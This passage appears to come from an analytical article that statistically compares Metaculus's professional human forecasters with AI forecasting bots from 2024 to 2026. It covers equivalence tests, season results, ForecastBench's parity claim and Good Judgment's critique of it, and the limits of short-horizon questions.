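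To show that the teams are about equally good, Metaculus would need an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest gap that is too small to matter, and asks whether the data rule out anything larger. By the usual 5% standard, the teams count as equivalent if a 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the margin on both sides of zero. (It is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction.)

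The 90% interval for Spring 2026 is about −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would pass with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 3. For the summer, the interval is roughly −5.5 to 5, so they would narrowly fail even with a margin of 5. By this test, the spring result is stronger evidence of parity, although the summer average is closer to zero.

The conclusion then depends on the margin, and 5 points is generous. If every event had a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who randomly said 35% or 65% would lose about 5 points per question to one who always said 50%, and few people would call that difference negligible. Analysts also have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives the desired answer. Metaculus did not set a margin in its Spring analysis.

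Proving that the Pros are slightly better would be just as hard. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, using a one-sided test at 5%, is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / gap)²

With a standard deviation of 18 and a gap of 1.25 points, this comes to about 1,300 questions. At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than four years, and the bots would change long before then. With the summer's larger standard deviation, the total rises to about 4,000 questions.

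A gap must be at least 4.5 points for a single season like Spring 2026 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gap was 1.25 points, the chance of a significant result was about one in six. Having the Pros forecast all 297 scored questions would have lowered the detectable gap to about 2.6 points, but roughly tripled their work.

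## The results since 2024 and the standard of professional level

The Pros had the better average in all six published comparisons. Their lead was statistically significant in three of the first four, but small enough to be due to chance in both 2026 seasons.

| Season | Shared questions | Bots in the team | Average score | 95% interval | p-value of the change since the previous season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
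| Q3 2024 | 113 (weighted) | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | |
| Q4 2024 | 96 (weighted) | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.23 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.74 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.0001 |
| Summer 2026 | about 100 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.78 |

The summer's question count and interval are estimates. The p-values are calculations from the published intervals, except the last, which Wilson reported.

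Only the jump between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 is statistically clear. Chance could easily explain the two earlier changes that Metaculus reported under the titles "Bots Are Closing The Gap" (Q4 2024) and "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (the next results). After Q2 2025, Metaculus noted that the true gap might have been constant at 15 points. The four early scores fit a constant 15-point gap well (a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.3).

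The average score across each year's seasons was −10.1 in 2024, −18.9 in 2025 and −0.8 in 2026. The decline from 2024 to 2025 could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the improvement from 2024 to 2026 probably is not (p = 0.02). The 95% interval for the two 2026 seasons combined is about −4.4 to 2.9.

In 2024 the Pros were mainly better at telling which events would happen. In Q3, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, their average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 21 points for the bot team. The bots also overestimated how often events would happen. When they forecast 29%, the event occurred 12% of the time. A developer can correct that bias with a simple adjustment, but separating the Yes questions from the No questions takes better information or reasoning. Metaculus found that the single bot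 that faced the Pros in Q4 had no obvious bias, but its average forecast was still only 26 points higher on Yes questions than on No questions, compared with 44 points for the Pros.

### Early 2025 and the types of question

Metaculus offered two explanations for the bots' weak scores in early 2025. The bots had to answer numeric and multiple-choice questions for the first time, and the Pros may have improved with practice as a team. Scores by question type help test the first explanation.

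| Season | Binary | Numeric | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48 questions) | −8.7 (20) | −37.5 (24) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) | −32.9 (17) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | +3.47 (27 or 21) | −5.02 (9) |

New question types explain the bots' Q1 2025 score well. Wilson and Bash reported a score of −9.8 on binary questions, which is between the two scores from 2024, when every question was binary. Multiple-choice questions made up about a quarter of all questions in Q1 2025 and accounted for nearly three-fifths of the points the bots lost.

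The explanation fits Q2 less well. Without multiple-choice questions, the bot team would still have averaged about −17, and its binary score was lower than in any earlier season. With around 50 binary questions a season, the low binary score could be noise, but it would also be expected if the Pros were getting better.

The evidence that the Pros improved is indirect. A Metac Bot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, finished 4th of 55 bots in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2. If that bot stayed roughly the same, its rivals must have improved, and the Pros must have improved too to keep their lead. But Metaculus changed the bot's news source and prompt, and OpenAI updated the model. A similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much more erratic results, going from 13th to 42nd, 34th and 54th.

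By Spring 2026 the bots had improved on all three question types. Their numeric score was positive, but it is unclear how many questions it covers. Metaculus counts 27 numeric questions in the season but labels the average as covering 21 "continuous" ones. The smaller number fits better, because with 27 the three averages would combine to −1.11 instead of the published −1.25. The other six questions probably had whole-number answers. Even 27 questions are too few to establish that bots are better than Pros at numeric forecasting.

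Better AI models and better programs around them probably both contributed to the jump. In Q2 2025, three of the ten bots on the team were simple Metac Bots. In Spring 2026 none were, and the best Metac Bot finished 18th of 173. Developers had learned to get more out of the models than a simple prompt could. They also had newer models. The ten highest-scoring developers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later.

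### Ranking the forecasters individually

A typical bot on the bot team may forecast worse than a typical Pro even when the two teams are nearly equal. Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually by total peer score on the shared questions. Pros took all of the top ten places in both early 2025 seasons, nine in Spring 2026 and six in Summer 2026.

In the spring, the ten Pros had an average peer score of 22.6 per question. Six of the bot team's ten members made the top 20 of the joint ranking, and those six averaged 18.0. Two forecasters' peer scores on a question share a baseline, so the difference between them is nearly the same as a head-to-head score. The average Pro therefore led these six bots by between four and five points, although the Pro team led the full bot team by only 1.25.

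Combining forecasts must have helped the bots more than the Pros, probably because the Pros confer, so each Pro's forecast already includes some of what the others know. The bots don't confer, which leaves more individual errors for the median to cancel. The individual ranking therefore compares bots working alone with people who have help from a team.

The best bots now score within the Pros' range. In the spring GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49, between the ninth-placed Pro's 20.57 and the tenth's 18.58. In the summer only four Pros finished above every bot, according to Wilson, so the best bot outranked the other six. Some of this is luck, because the number of bots rose from 173 to 274, and a larger group is more likely to include one that has an exceptionally good season. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous for this reason.

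### Counting the questions won

The Pros look even better when measured by how often they outscored the bots. In Spring 2026, they did so on 64% of the 99 shared questions, or about 63 to the bots' 36.

A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each team were equally likely to win any question. The two-sided p-value is about 0.009, though this calculation is not Metaculus's own. The Pros' advantage in questions won is therefore statistically significant, but their advantage in average score is not.

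The two results are compatible because the sign test counts wins regardless of their size, and the bots' wins were larger. If the Pros won by an average of 10 points on the questions where they did better, the bots must have won by an average of about 14 on the others.

This pattern would arise if the Pros made more extreme forecasts, as they did in 2024. In Q4 of that year, the lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2%, compared with 7% for the bot. On a question with those two forecasts, the Pros gain 5 points if the event doesn't happen and lose 125 if it does. If the true chance is 4%, they win 24 of every 25 such questions on average but only break even overall. Even so, the count is some evidence that the Pros were more often closer to the outcome on an ordinary question in the spring.

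### ForecastBench and Good Judgment's reply

Other evidence from 2026 points towards parity. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, takes half of its questions from data series such as stock prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

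The institute's October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still found superforecasters ahead of the best model. By July 2026 the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Like Metaculus's results, these don't prove equality, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

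Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026), mainly because the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The institute must extrapolate from them to compare today's AI systems with people who never saw today's questions, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team.

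Good Judgment also suspected some AI systems of copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it.

Metaculus's comparison avoids most of these problems. Its Pros work as a team and answer the same new questions as the bots in the same season. In 2024 Metaculus tried to avoid questions with close equivalents on other sites or in financial markets. However, it shared some of the Spring 2026 questions with its main site, so bots may have been able to copy forecasts from there.

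A bot named cassi, apparently from the same company, finished 14th in Metaculus's spring ranking, behind all ten Pros. This only suggests that the human benchmark may matter a lot, because the questions and perhaps the version of the system were different.

Good Judgment supported its case by citing Metaculus, where the Pros had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin". The phrase comes from Metaculus's May 2026 synthesis, whose latest comparison was from Q2 2025. The Pros have kept their lead since that quarter, but the margin has fallen from 20 points to about one or less. Metaculus's comparison has the better-designed human benchmark that Good Judgment wanted, and its result is now nearly the same as ForecastBench's.

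Good Judgment argued that many ForecastBench questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database and don't resemble the novel problems decision-makers face. This criticism applies more easily to Metaculus, because the same is true of its questions about gasoline prices and Tesla deliveries.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on the main site. Metaculus's simple bots have done respectably there, and one came 33rd of 1,130 participants in Spring 2026. However, many participants answered only a few questions, and Metaculus pointed out that 33rd place was below the middle among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them.

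More elaborate bots have done much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the AI company Preseen, which de Neufville works with, came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still in progress, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth.

These Cup rankings are weaker evidence of professional skill than the Pro comparison. The Cup uses ordinary peer scores, which reward forecasting early and updating often, and a bot can do both without getting tired. Participants can also see the Community Prediction once Metaculus reveals it. Luck also affects the rankings. The bot in first place in August, laertes, had finished outside the top 20 in the spring's joint ranking of bots and Pros. One tournament is not enough to tell whether it has improved or the Cup's format suits it.

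### The leaderboard of single-prompt models

In May 2026, another Metaculus measure showed the Pros much further ahead. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard that runs major AI models with a fixed prompt on most open questions. The best model trailed the Pros by about 16 points, and a straight-line projection suggested that such models would overtake them around June 2027.

Much of the difference comes from what each measure tests. On the leaderboard, a model gets little help beyond access to current news, while tournament bots may run many searches and combine several models. In Fall 2025 the five best of these bots beat comparable simple ones by 5 to 11 points per question. Combining ten bots into a team added about three more points in Spring 2026. These gains can't be added because the scores come from different questions and opponents, but they are large enough to account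 for most of the 16 points.

The leaderboard also lags behind the newest models, because a model appears only after enough of its forecasts have resolved. Metaculus estimated that new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, gaining 16 points takes 18 months, so a projected date of June 2027 implies that the leading model in May dated from around the end of 2025.

The same trend would put a model released in December 2026 about five points behind the Pros before any help from a developer's program. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) made a similar adjustment for the best bots, put them at about 31 points against the Pros' 36, and expected parity in about six months. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said the best specialized systems already equaled or beat top humans, and expected general models such as ChatGPT and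 Claude to catch up by the end of the year. The Summer 2026 result fits the claim about specialized systems for a team of bots, though individual Pros still held the top four places.

### Questions that resolve within months

All of the tournament questions resolve within a few months. The Spring 2026 questions, for example, covered events between January and May. Good Judgment pointed out this limitation even when it cited the Pros' lead, and the limitation still applies now that the lead has nearly disappeared.

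When a question resolves within a few weeks or months, a forecaster can start from the latest gasoline price or company report and estimate how much such figures usually change. Over five or ten years, current data is much less useful, and the forecast depends more on judging how technologies, governments or alliances might develop. Bots that are good at finding recent data could lose some of their advantage on these long-range questions. But people may also find such questions much harder, so it isn't clear that the Pros would pull ahead.

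A direct test would take too long to be useful. A question asked in 2026 about events in 2031 would produce a score only after developers had replaced every bot that answered it. Metaculus could get an early indication by checking whether the Pros do better relative to the bots on questions that take months to resolve than on those that take days, but it did not divide the scores this way in its Spring 2026 analysis.

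The tournaments also leave out conditional questions, which Alexander's November article lists among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. One example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Such questions are hard to score because only one of the two election results will happen, but people choosing between policies often need the answers.
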